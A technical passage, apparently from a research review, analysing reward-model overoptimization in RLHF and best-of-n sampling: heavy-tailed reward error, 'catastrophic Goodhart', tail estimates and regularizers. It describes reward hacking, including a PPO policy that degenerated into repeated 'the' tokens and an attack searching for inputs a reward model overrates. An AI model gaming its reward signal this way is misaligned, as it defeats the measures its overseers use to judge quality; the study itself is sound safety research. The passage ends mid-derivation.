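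The last step holds as long as responses with large errors have the same average gold reward as responses with small ones, even if error and quality are not fully independent. A fall in gold reward below its starting level therefore shows that average quality varies with the size of the error.

### What the measured curves rule out

If the gold score peaks and then falls as n grows in best-of-n sampling, the proxy's error cannot be independent noise with a log-concave density, such as the normal noise in the regressional identity. Gao and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Coste and colleagues all observed best-of-n declines, so this model is wrong for their proxies. The error could still be uneven noise like that in the table, heavy-tailed noise, or error that depends on quality.

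Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and quality, since the public reward models they examined looked light-tailed. They also mention that OpenAI's models may have had heavy-tailed error, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the public ones. The decline may instead be a dip on the way to the limit of strong optimization. Their theorems on light-tailed noise describe only that limit, and the table shows that gold reward under best-of-n can dip before reaching it.

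The results apply less directly to PPO, because a trained policy's probability ratios need not increase with the proxy reward. Training can favor the worse of two responses with equal proxy rewards. Some evidence suggests that this matters little for average quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that human labelers rated PPO and best-of-n policies similarly when their average proxy rewards were the same, even though PPO had moved further from the reference policy.

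Randomly flipped labels made the best-of-n decline easier to see in the experiments of Coste and colleagues. This does not contradict the argument above, because independent noise in the labels is different from independent noise in the scores. With unlimited data, random flips would leave the correct order of the responses unchanged, because the better response would still win most comparisons. With limited data, the flips make it harder for the proxy to learn that order. The resulting errors depend on which features the network learned, and they can be related to quality.

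There is much less evidence that the gold reward falls below its starting level than that it reaches a turning point. Gao and colleagues published their gold-reward curves as plots, without numerical values for the ends of the runs. Coste and colleagues and Wen and colleagues describe declines but don't say whether the gold reward ended below its starting level. The clearest candidate is the first training round in Wolf and colleagues' experiments, where the gold score became negative beyond about 200 nats. That is a fall below the starting level only if the original policy scored at least zero on their gold model. Even then, because they used PPO, the result would not strictly rule out reward error that is independent of quality.

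A best-of-n experiment with a weak proxy could settle the question. If the quadratic formula holds and gold reward peaks at 2 nats (n of about 19), gold reward should return to zero at 8 nats (n of about 8,100). Both Gao and colleagues and Coste and colleagues sampled more responses than that. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1 in the gold reward, the standard error would be about 0.03, small enough to detect a modest fall below zero. Such a fall would show dependence, but an average that stays above zero would not rule it out and could hide prompts on which the gold reward fell below its start.

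## Heavy-tailed reward error and the return to baseline

Under best-of-n, independent reward error can cause a turning point if its density isn't log-concave. Heavy-tailed error is the main example, and Kwa and colleagues built their theory around it. They call it "catastrophic Goodhart" when the proxy reward grows without limit while the gold reward stays at the reference policy's average. The name overstates the result, since such a policy is no worse than the starting model.

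### A large proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy and has a finite mean. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any reward level and any positive KL bound, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence from the reference policy below that bound.

Their construction takes a target c and a threshold t above c. It raises the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t and scales down the probability of the rest. The responses above the threshold score at least t, so they contribute at least c to the average. If T(t) is the reference probability of scoring above t, the KL divergence is

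$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{T(t)} + \Big(1-\frac{c}{t}\Big)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-T(t)}.$$

As t grows, the second term goes to zero. The first term does too, because it is at most (c/t)·(−log T(t)), and for a heavy tail −log T(t) grows more slowly than any multiple of t.

For example, a Pareto proxy reward with T(x) = 1/x³ for x above 1 has an average of 1.5. With c = 10, the construction gives these policies:

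| Threshold t | Probability of scoring above t | Average proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 |

Light tails prevent this. For an exponential reward with mean 1, −log T(t) equals t, so the same move requires a KL divergence of about c nats for any large t. For a standard normal reward, −log T(t) is about t²/2, so the required KL divergence grows like ct/2. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average of a light-tailed reward stays bounded when the KL divergence is bounded, and that the gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does. Mroueh's square-root ceiling is a sharper version for sub-Gaussian rewards.

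If the gold reward is light-tailed and the KL divergence goes to zero, the average gold reward must return to its starting value. At a KL divergence of 0.020 nats, the average of a sub-Gaussian gold reward with σ = 1 is within 0.2 of its starting value. The argument doesn't require the error to be independent of the gold reward.

Kwa and colleagues also show that a language model can represent these policies. The model appends one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so suitable next-token probabilities can produce any distribution over responses.

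One consequence for derivations is that the tilted policy no longer exists, because the average of exp(λr) is infinite for every positive λ. The KL-penalized reward has no maximum, however strong the penalty. But the construction doesn't explain the hump in the gold reward, because on a plot of gold reward against d, its policies are near the origin, where every gold-reward curve starts.

### Whether training finds such policies

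The theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training reaches them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one of many families of policies with high reward, and think it more likely that the proxy reward and the KL divergence both grow during training. In that case the gold reward might improve.

Reinforcement learning trains the policy on responses it samples. In the last row of the table, the responses above the threshold have a combined reference probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so ordinary sampling would never produce one. Training can reach them only through intermediate responses that become steadily more rewarding.

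Kwa and colleagues deliberately built such a path. They trained Pythia 1B, a small public language model, with PPO and treated a reward model's score as the gold reward. The proxy was that score plus a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to target a divergence of 0.5. Midway through training, the responses were still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later they consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward exceeded a billion. The experiment shows that PPO can find the failure when each small step toward it raises the proxy reward, although capping the reward would have prevented it here.

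Kwa and colleagues also argue informally that a cap on KL divergence can make the failure likely. A policy could adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme those exploits are. More extreme exploits increase the KL divergence, so to stay under the cap the policy must lower quality or exploit less often. Once exploits supply most of the average reward, lowering quality reduces reward less than exploiting less often does. Quality would then return to the baseline.

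### What a very high score implies about quality

Another model of optimization keeps only the responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t, then raises t. Kwa and colleagues show that, as t rises, the average gold reward of the kept responses returns to the overall average under three conditions. The error must be independent of the gold reward, the error's tail must meet a slightly stronger condition than being heavy, and the gold reward's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.

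With heavy-tailed error, a very high score is almost uninformative about quality, because a small shift in a large threshold barely changes the probability that the error exceeds it. For example, if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, a response with a gold reward of 1 is ((t + 1)/(t − 1))³ times as likely to score above t as a response with a gold reward of −1. This ratio is 1.83 at t = 10, 1.06 at t = 100 and 1.006 at t = 1,000. With standard normal error, the ratio is about 600 million at t = 10.

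The table summarizes the theorems, including the one for the tilted policy with light-tailed error.

| Optimization | Tails | Independence needed? | Gold reward in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some policy with vanishing KL | Heavy proxy, light gold | No | Returns to start |
| Threshold on the proxy | Heavy error, much lighter gold | Yes | Returns to start |
| Tilted policy, weakening penalty | Light error and gold | Yes | Grows without limit |
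| Threshold on the proxy | Error lighter than every exponential | Yes | Grows without limit |

The last two rows also assume that the gold reward has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues give an example to show that independence between error and gold reward matters even for light tails. Gold reward is standard normal. The error is normal with mean zero for responses whose gold reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from the responses in that middle range. They say that the average gold reward above a threshold goes to 0 as the threshold rises. The correct limit is 1, because the responses in the middle range most likely to exceed a high threshold are those with gold reward near 1. Their conclusion still holds, because the average would have grown without limit if the error had been independent of gold reward.

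### The curve for best-of-n

For best-of-n, the same reasoning gives a whole curve. Suppose the error's upper tail shrinks like x^(−ν), so its density shrinks like x^(−ν−1). At a proxy score c far above typical gold rewards, this density changes slowly over the plausible range of g, and expanding it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid r=c]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,g \approx \frac{\nu+1}{c}\,\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(g).$$

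The highest of n scores grows like n^(1/ν), so the gain in gold reward eventually shrinks like n^(−1/ν). Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove this rate in *Whether or Where?* for a bounded gold reward and Student-t error, a standard family of power-law distributions. Because log n is close to d² for large n, the gain shrinks roughly like exp(−d²/ν).

In a simple example, half of the responses have a gold reward of 1 and half have −1. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus an independent error that exceeds x with probability 1/(1 + x)³, so the correlation between proxy and gold reward is 0.76. The third column below is computed by numerical integration, and the last column gives the values of the quadratic formula with the same peak.

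| n | d | Average gold reward | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.33 | −0.66 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.16 | −1.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 0.04 | −4.19 |

With heavy-tailed error, gold reward rises and then falls, but the fall slows down and never crosses zero. The quadratic formula's values fall faster and faster, and the last two are below −1, the lowest gold reward in the example.

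The advance prediction by Gao and colleagues favors an accelerating fall, but their data may not have extended far enough to rule out a return to baseline. In the example, the derived curve starts to flatten at about twice the peak's value of d, where the quadratic formula also crosses zero. If the measured peak had been at d = 2, data up to n = 60,000 would have reached only 1.6 times that value.

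El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the gold reward also rises and then returns to baseline when it is uniformly distributed and the error follows a power law. Between the peak and the return, the proxy and gold rewards are negatively correlated among the selected responses. For log-normal error, their numerical results show a second rise after the fall, though they doubt that the calculation is reliable. A theorem by Gui, Shao and colleagues implies that the gold reward must eventually return to its starting average in this case too, so any second rise would be temporary.

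Simulations show that the turning point can fall within the range that experiments cover. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 65,536, in most cases with a gold reward whose standard deviation was twice that of the error. For log-normal and Student-t errors, the gold reward peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations, and near the end of the range in the sixth. With Lévy-distributed error, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never noticeably raised the gold reward.

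The turning point can also lie far outside that range. Gui, Shao and colleagues simulated Student-t errors up to n = 512. Gold reward always declined clearly when ν was 6 or less. It showed no clear decline at ν = 30, although it must eventually return to baseline. At n = 512, the factor n^(−1/ν) is still 0.81 for ν = 30, compared with 0.08 for ν = 2.5. A rising curve therefore doesn't show that the error is light-tailed.

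They also tested learned reward models on tasks with checkable answers. In public data with 32 responses per prompt, declines were rare and all occurred in code generation. Choosing the best of 32 responses reaches a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, so this result is weak evidence about stronger selection.

One of their tests with 256 responses per prompt is hard to explain with independent error of any kind. A reward model scored answers to math problems without the questions in its input. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower at n = 256. The top-scoring 1% of answers were correct 3 percentage points less often than answers overall. Independent error can at most make a high score uninformative, so it can't make the top-scoring answers worse than average. When the input included the questions, the top 1% were correct 5 points more often than average.

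### Measurements of reward tails

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

They checked the tails with a quantile plot and the Hill estimator. The plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a reference distribution, and it is a straight line if the two match. The Hill estimator divides each of the top k scores by the (k+1)th highest score, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a power-law tail, the estimate settles near 1/ν over a range of k.

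The Pythia scores on random tokens and the Starling scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 in part of its range, which would mean ν = 5 if the estimate were stable. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails. They gave more weight to the results on generated text because it resembles what a real reference policy produces.

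The Hill estimate is awkward for rewards because it depends on the scale's zero point. A score of 10 with a threshold of 5 contributes log 2 = 0.69. Adding 5 to every score and to the threshold reduces this to log 1.5 = 0.41. The zero of a reward model is a convention, so a finite sample can give different estimates for equivalent models.

Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme rewards directly. An algorithm changed tokens step by step to raise Starling's score, reaching a best value of 2.2377. Llama 2 gives that text a log probability of −1,339.70. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of

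$$0.01\,(\log 0.01 + 1339.70) = 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

and would gain 0.01 × (2.2377 + 0.3329) = 0.0257 in average reward. The paper prints both sums with a wrong sign. The stated gain is correct if the base policy's average reward is −0.3329, and would be 0.019 if it were +0.3329. Either gain is tiny for the cost, since 13.35 nats is enough to keep only the best one in about 630,000 of the model's own responses. The search therefore found no evidence of catastrophic Goodhart, although a stronger search might.

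*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives reasons for caution about tail estimates. In tests of a toxicity classifier, an apparently large difference in tail shape shrank from 0.28 with 2,000 prompts to 0.009 with 30,000. The classifier's scores also looked heavy-tailed on their original scale of 0 to 1, but light-tailed after Zhou converted them to log odds. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues neither fitted a parametric tail distribution nor checked the fit's stability. Their samples were probably large enough to do so. The top 5% of 16,000 scores contains 800 values, which by Zhou's formula gives a standard error of about 0.035 for a nearly exponential tail.

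*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimated reward tails separately for 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, and found that they differed greatly. But it rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and counted a tail as heavy if many responses were close to the maximum. Kwa and colleagues use the term in almost the opposite sense, so the result can't confirm or refute their theory.

All these studies measured a model's scores, not the reward error. If error and gold reward are independent, a light-tailed proxy rules out an error with a heavy upper tail, because large errors would produce large proxy scores. Without independence, a response with an ordinary proxy score can have a huge error because its gold reward is extremely low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang likewise note that the upper tail of the error can mirror the lower tail of the true goal. An experiment with a gold reward model could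 measure the tail of the error directly.

### Rényi penalties and artificial heavy tails

Lambert describes KL divergence as still the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing it with a Rényi divergence of order a above 1. In the Pareto example, as the threshold rises from 100 to 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.0003 nats but the Rényi divergence of order 2 rises from 9.2 to 18.4, so the penalty on the construction no longer shrinks toward zero.

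For an error tail of x^(−ν), the construction's Rényi divergence of order a grows with t only if a is above ν/(ν − 1), which is 1.5 for the Pareto example. This threshold is higher for heavier tails.

Zhang and colleagues bound the gain in proxy reward for tails that satisfy their exponential-type condition with parameter θ:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi r-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,r \le K\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_a(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+B\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big).$$

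K is the scale of the reward's tail, and B depends only on a and θ. The right side is positive even when the policy hasn't changed, so the bound can't predict the start of the curve. For best-of-n, the Rényi divergence is close to log n at large n, so the bound grows as (log n)^(1/θ), the same rate as the expected maximum of n rewards. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart is true of the proxy reward, but the gold reward can still return to baseline when the proxy reward is finite.

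They tested the idea with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. A 0.5-billion-parameter reward model supplied the proxy reward, and a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each proxy score to a power κ of 6, 8 or 10 and kept the score's original sign. If the original scores are sub-Gaussian, the transformed scores have θ = 2/κ. With a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it usually rose and then leveled off.

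The comparison is somewhat biased toward the Rényi penalty. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of order greater than 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore had a penalty at least as strong, and may have leveled off partly because their policies stayed closer to the reference policy. A fairer test would compare policies with the same KL divergence or the same proxy reward.

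The power transform also shows that a theory based on proxy tails alone can't determine the gold-reward curve for best-of-n. The transform preserves the order of the scores, so best-of-n picks the same responses for every κ and the curve doesn't change. The curve depends on the average gold reward at each proxy rank. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, maximizes the average score, so stretching the top scores changes which policy is best.

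Zhang and colleagues also ran an attack in which heavy tails appeared without a transform. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy searched for token sequences that a reward model overrated, including meaningless ones. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties reduced both effects. These tails developed during optimization, whereas the theorems of Kwa and colleagues assume a heavy tail under the reference policy. A reward model's scores can look light-tailed on ordinary responses even if the model makes extreme errors on responses that an optimizer learns to produce.

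### Tails when error depends on quality

A commenter in the forum discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* points out that, without independence, the outcome depends mostly on how good the responses with extreme errors are. Two formal models support this.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), gold reward and error are first jointly normal with variances A and B and covariance C. If A is larger than B, the average gold reward above a high proxy threshold m is about

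$$\frac{A+C}{A+B+2C}\,m,$$

so it keeps growing even when the error depends on quality. The correlation between proxy and gold reward among the selected responses goes to zero, but this does no harm. It falls because the selected proxy scores lie close together, not because a higher score has stopped predicting a better response.

In their other model, gold reward is exponential with mean 1, and responses with gold reward closer to zero are more likely to have large errors. Across all responses, the error has a Pareto tail. As the proxy threshold rises, the average gold reward falls to zero, its minimum, instead of returning to 1.

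Majka and El-Mhamdi find that gold reward falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. This is true for a given increase in the proxy threshold but not for a given amount of selection. In their model, the average gold reward above a high threshold approximately equals the fraction of responses that pass it. Selecting the top 1% therefore gives an average gold reward of about 0.01, whatever the tail exponent. The exponent only stretches the proxy scale, much like the power transform, and barely changes the curve of gold reward against KL divergence.

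El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which gold reward falls without limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of gold reward, so checks for bias or unequal variance would not detect the problem. But the error's power-law tail is slightly heavier for worse responses. If the variance is small, the proxy ranks ordinary responses well and selection helps at first. Under extreme selection, worse and worse responses dominate because their errors have the heaviest tails. Bad responses can also dominate without heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that with normally distributed scores, incorrect answers eventually dominate best-of-n if their scores vary more than those of correct answers, even if their average score is lower.

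El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model can therefore produce gold reward that rises, peaks and then falls below its starting level, which independent error cannot. It still doesn't reproduce the quadratic formula, because to leading order its gold reward falls by about 0.6 per unit of d at large d, approaching a straight line instead of a parabola.

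## Reward error that depends on the response

A reward error that depends on quality is not enough to make the gold reward rise and then fall. In the jointly normal model of Majka and El-Mhamdi, the gold reward keeps rising. If the error could vary more than the gold reward, which they rule out, the gold reward could fall from the start, but it still would not rise first. For it to rise and then fall, the average gold reward must increase with the proxy score among ordinary responses and decrease among the highest-scoring ones.

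### The average gold reward at each proxy rank

Best-of-n uses proxy scores only to put responses in order, so its gold-reward curve depends on a single function. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of the responses at proxy rank u, where the rank is again the probability that a fresh draw has a lower proxy reward. If no two responses tie, best-of-n selects rank u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so its average gold reward is

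$$R(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

This holds for any tails and any dependence between error and quality. It also holds for an average over prompts, if we first average g(u) over the prompts at each rank.

Two kinds of reward error with the same g(u) give the same best-of-n curve. We therefore can't tell from a hump that stays above its starting level whether the error is uneven independent noise or depends on quality. To distinguish them, we need the gold and proxy scores of individual responses.

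Integrating by parts gives the effect of drawing one more response:

$$R(n+1)-R(n) = \int_0^1 g'(u)\,u^{n}(1-u)\,du.$$

This is a weighted sum of the slopes of g, and the weight concentrates on the highest-scoring responses as n grows. At n = 147, where the running example of the quadratic fit peaks, about 95% of the weight lies on the top 3.2% of responses. At n = 1,000, the same share lies on the top 0.5%. So a measured turning point mostly reflects how g behaves on a small fraction of high-scoring responses.

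### Working backwards from the quadratic fit

This derivation is not from a published paper. We start from the fitted best-of-n formula, d(α − βd), and look for a way to produce it by making the reward error depend on the response.

Suppose that under the reference policy the proxy reward is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and that responses with proxy score s have an average gold reward of

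$$a s - b\,(s^2-\sigma^2),$$

where a and b are positive. The σ² inside the brackets makes the overall average zero. The tilted policy moves the average proxy score to some value μ and leaves the variance at σ². The average of s² is then μ² + σ², so the average gold reward is aμ − bμ². The KL divergence is μ²/(2σ²), which means that μ = √2·σd. Substituting this gives

$$R(d) = \sqrt2\,a\sigma\,d - 2b\sigma^2 d^2 = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad \alpha=\sqrt2\,a\sigma,\quad \beta=2b\sigma^2.$$

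The match is exact at every distance. With σ = 1, the running example (α = 1, β = 0.25) requires a = 0.707 and b = 0.125. The average gold reward then rises with the proxy score until the score reaches 2.83, which 0.23% of responses exceed. It drops below the starting average at a score of 5.83, which about three responses in a billion exceed.

If the gold reward has variance 1, the linear term accounts for 50% of that variance and the quadratic term for 3%. The quadratic term causes the whole decline, but it would be easy to miss in an ordinary sample of responses.

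The derivation uses the tilted policy, but the fit describes best-of-n. With the same a and b, the average gold reward under best-of-n follows from the mean and variance of the largest of n normal scores:

| n | d | Tilted policy at the same d | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.09 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

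Best-of-n peaks later, at an n of roughly 300 instead of 147, because it gains slightly less proxy reward per unit of d and its scores vary less. Its curve is still almost exactly quadratic, and d(1.02 − 0.236d) stays within about 0.01 of every value in the last column, a difference too small for most experiments to measure.

This model explains why the fit is a parabola in d. When proxy scores are normal, d is proportional to the average proxy score, so a parabola in the score becomes a parabola in d. The coefficient α reflects how well the proxy ranks ordinary responses, and β reflects how sharply the relation bends. The model also produces the lower tail required for the quadratic fall to continue indefinitely, since the probability of a gold reward below −x shrinks roughly like exp(−x/β).

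Under the tilted policy, the covariance between the two rewards is (a − 2bμ)σ², which turns negative at the peak. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as a correlation between proxy and true reward that exists under a base policy and breaks down under optimization, and this result fits that definition.

The weak point is the assumption that average gold reward is a parabola in the proxy score s. Any smooth relation is close to a parabola over a short enough range, but here the range has to extend to a score of about 4.3, the average for best-of-60,000. Other shapes would change the curve. With σ = 1, for instance, adding a multiple of s³ − 3s to the average gold reward adds the same multiple of μ³ = 2√2·d³ to the tilted policy's curve. The success of the advance prediction at n = 60,000 is therefore some evidence that such terms are small for the proxies that Gao and colleagues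 trained. It doesn't explain why they would be small, and the derivation doesn't predict how β changes with the size of the proxy.

Normal proxy scores are also only an approximation, because the best-of-n proxy curve they imply bends slightly the opposite way from the measured one.

The same approach also cannot reproduce the reinforcement learning formula, d(α − β log d). The formula has an infinite slope at the origin, but under normal proxy scores the tilted policy's gold curve has a finite slope there for every g for which the averages exist. A model of this kind could at best resemble the formula away from the origin.

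### How many turning points a curve can have

Khalaf and colleagues use the same rank formula to ask what shapes the gold-reward curve can take. Their main theorem is that, for any bounded gold reward, the best-of-n curve either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They conclude that the curve has four possible shapes: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and steady decline. A corollary is that the slopes of g at the lowest and highest ranks determine which shape occurs.

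The theorem is too strong as stated. For a counterexample, take

$$g(u) = u - u^{30} + 0.1\,u^{1000}, \qquad R(n) = \frac{n}{n+1}-\frac{n}{n+30}+\frac{0.1\,n}{n+1000}.$$

This gold reward is bounded and never negative, as the theorem requires. The curve reaches 0.69 at n = 5, falls to 0.078 at n = 1,000 and rises to 0.094 at n = 10,000, so it has two turning points. Since g slopes upward at both ends, this curve would count as steady improvement under the corollary.

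The error is in the use of a theorem by Samuel Karlin, which limits how often an integral can change sign as n varies, provided the function being averaged stays fixed. Khalaf and colleagues apply it to the gold reward multiplied by 1/n + log u, which changes with n.

A weaker statement is true: if g rises up to some rank u₀ and falls after it, the curve has at most one turning point. Dividing the expression for R(n+1) − R(n) by u₀ⁿ leaves its sign unchanged and turns the weight into (u/u₀)ⁿ(1 − u). As n grows, this weight shrinks at ranks below u₀, where g rises, and grows at ranks above u₀, where g falls. The expression can therefore change sign at most once, from positive to negative. More generally, the curve never has more turning points than g.

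So best-of-n alone doesn't guarantee the single hump in the published curves. The hump also depends on the shape of g, and it is enough for g to have a single peak. For individual prompts, g often doesn't have a single peak, as the sponge riddle showed, but averaging g over many prompts can smooth out their separate peaks.

Khalaf and colleagues use the formula to find the best n. Setting its derivative to zero gives

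$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0,$$

and their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically. It takes responses that have both a proxy score and a gold score, converts the proxy scores to ranks and searches for the root. The gold scores can come from a model that is too expensive to run on every response, since this calibration happens once. When the curve has several turning points, the equation has several roots, and one of them can be a minimum. In the counterexample the roots are near n = 5 and n = 1,100. Checking the gold reward on both sides of a root would catch this mistake.

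HedgeTune also handles soft best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of λ times its proxy rank. For a fixed n, the best λ is the one at which gold reward and proxy rank have zero covariance under the resulting policy. A similar condition holds at the tilted policy's turning point.

To test the method, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and built a proxy that agreed with the gold reward except among its top-scoring responses, where the relation was reversed. Even when the reversal covered only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ achieved about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

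They then trained 44-million-parameter proxies on gold-labeled data from Coste and colleagues and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward declined, HedgeTune located the peak. For proxies whose scores conflicted with the gold model's from the start, the best policy was the reference policy. The experiments show that the equation is useful once g has been measured, but they do not explain why g starts to decrease for the trained proxies.

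### Competing tails of correct and incorrect answers

For problems with checkable answers, the gold reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so g(u) is the probability that a response at rank u is correct. Yano and colleagues analyze best-of-n in this setting by comparing the highest-scoring correct response with the highest-scoring incorrect one. If a share p of responses is correct, n draws contain about np correct and n(1 − p) incorrect responses.

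The start of the curve depends on ordinary comparisons. Let q be the probability that a random correct response outscores a random incorrect one. Going from one draw to two changes the accuracy by p(1 − p)(2q − 1), so accuracy rises if q is above one half. For very large n, the outcome depends on which group has the heavier upper tail of scores. Combining the two gives four main cases:

| Correct responses usually score higher | Group with the dominant upper tail | Accuracy as n grows |
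|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises toward 1 |
| No | Correct | Falls at first, later rises toward 1 |
| Yes | Incorrect | Rises at first, later falls toward 0 |
| No | Incorrect | Falls toward 0 |

Suppose the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normal, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. The rise and fall in the third row then occurs when μ_c > μ_w and σ_w > σ_c. Under these conditions, the log odds that a response is correct are a downward parabola in its score, so the probability that it is correct has a single peak, and accuracy has exactly one turning point. The derivation resembles that of the quadratic formula, but the parabola here describes log odds, so accuracy stays between 0 and 1.

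Yano and colleagues estimate where the turnover happens by setting the approximate maxima of the two groups equal, μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n). The solution is

$$\log n^\star = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which incorrect responses catch up, not as the exact best n, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose half of the responses are correct. Their scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while the scores of the incorrect responses have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The formula gives n* ≈ 2,981. Numerical integration puts the peak accuracy, about 87%, near n = 25, and by n = 2,981 accuracy has dropped to about 73%. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best n in their synthetic tests, but it evidently doesn't always.

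Because the formula gives the logarithm of n*, small changes in the inputs can change n* by a large factor. In the same example, lowering σ_w from 1.5 to 1.4 raises n* from about 3,000 to about 270,000.

They tested the theory with six reward models on 2,878 combinations of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model, with 10,000 responses for each combination. In about 71% of cases, correct responses had a higher average score and incorrect ones had a larger variance, which is the condition for an eventual decline. But for each of the four reward models in their detailed tables, accuracy over all problems was higher at n = 8,192 than at any smaller n they list. With the smallest of these models, it rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192.

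There are two likely reasons. First, the condition concerns only the limit of large n, so the decline may begin beyond n = 8,192 on many problems. Second, the variance may be a poor guide to the upper tail. On the grade-school mathematics problems, the scores of incorrect responses had a longer lower tail under all six reward models. Very low scores increase the variance, but best-of-n never selects those responses. A normal distribution also often fits the scores badly. For one reward model, it passed a goodness-of-fit test for 45% of samples of correct responses and 23% of samples of incorrect ones.

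On the problems they class as showing reward hacking, accuracy with the smallest model fell from 15.8% at n = 32 to 3.7% at n = 8,192. This is weaker support than it seems, because a few responses determine the accuracy at the largest n. When n is close to the size of the pool, most samples contain at least one of the highest-scoring responses, so accuracy on each problem moves toward 0 or 1, and any group of problems chosen because their accuracy declined would end up near 0.

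Yano and colleagues also use the theory to decide when to stop sampling, without knowing which responses are correct. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct group. They stop when the other group has the larger variance and n has passed the estimated n*. With the smallest reward model and a limit of 8,192 samples, this saved 28% of the samples and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. On the problems with a decline, it raised accuracy only from 3.7% to 7.9%.

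Tail competition can explain why a proxy that is better than chance on ordinary pairs may still select wrong answers at large n. Unlike the quadratic formula, it predicts that the fall in accuracy levels off, because accuracy averaged over many problems should approach the share of problems on which correct responses have the dominant tail.

### A bound with a subtracted KL term

Mroueh derives an upper bound on gold reward and presents it as an explanation of the measured decline. The bound looks much like the quadratic formula written in terms of KL, α√KL − β·KL.

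The derivation compares two tilted policies of equal strength λ: π_proxy, which is tilted by the proxy reward, and π_gold, which is tilted by the gold reward and which nobody can train in practice. For either reward h, define

$$V_h = \frac1\lambda\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda(h-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}h)}.$$

By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, no policy can raise the average of h by more than KL/λ + V_h, and the policy tilted by h raises it by exactly this amount. Applying this to π_proxy, once with each reward, and subtracting gives

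$$\text{gold gain} \;\le\; \text{proxy gain} - (V_{\mathrm{proxy}}-V_{\mathrm{gold}}).$$

The difference in brackets measures how much the proxy overestimates the responses that π_gold favors. Mroueh then assumes that this overestimation grows at least in proportion to the KL divergence of π_gold, with some constant δ. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian, the result is

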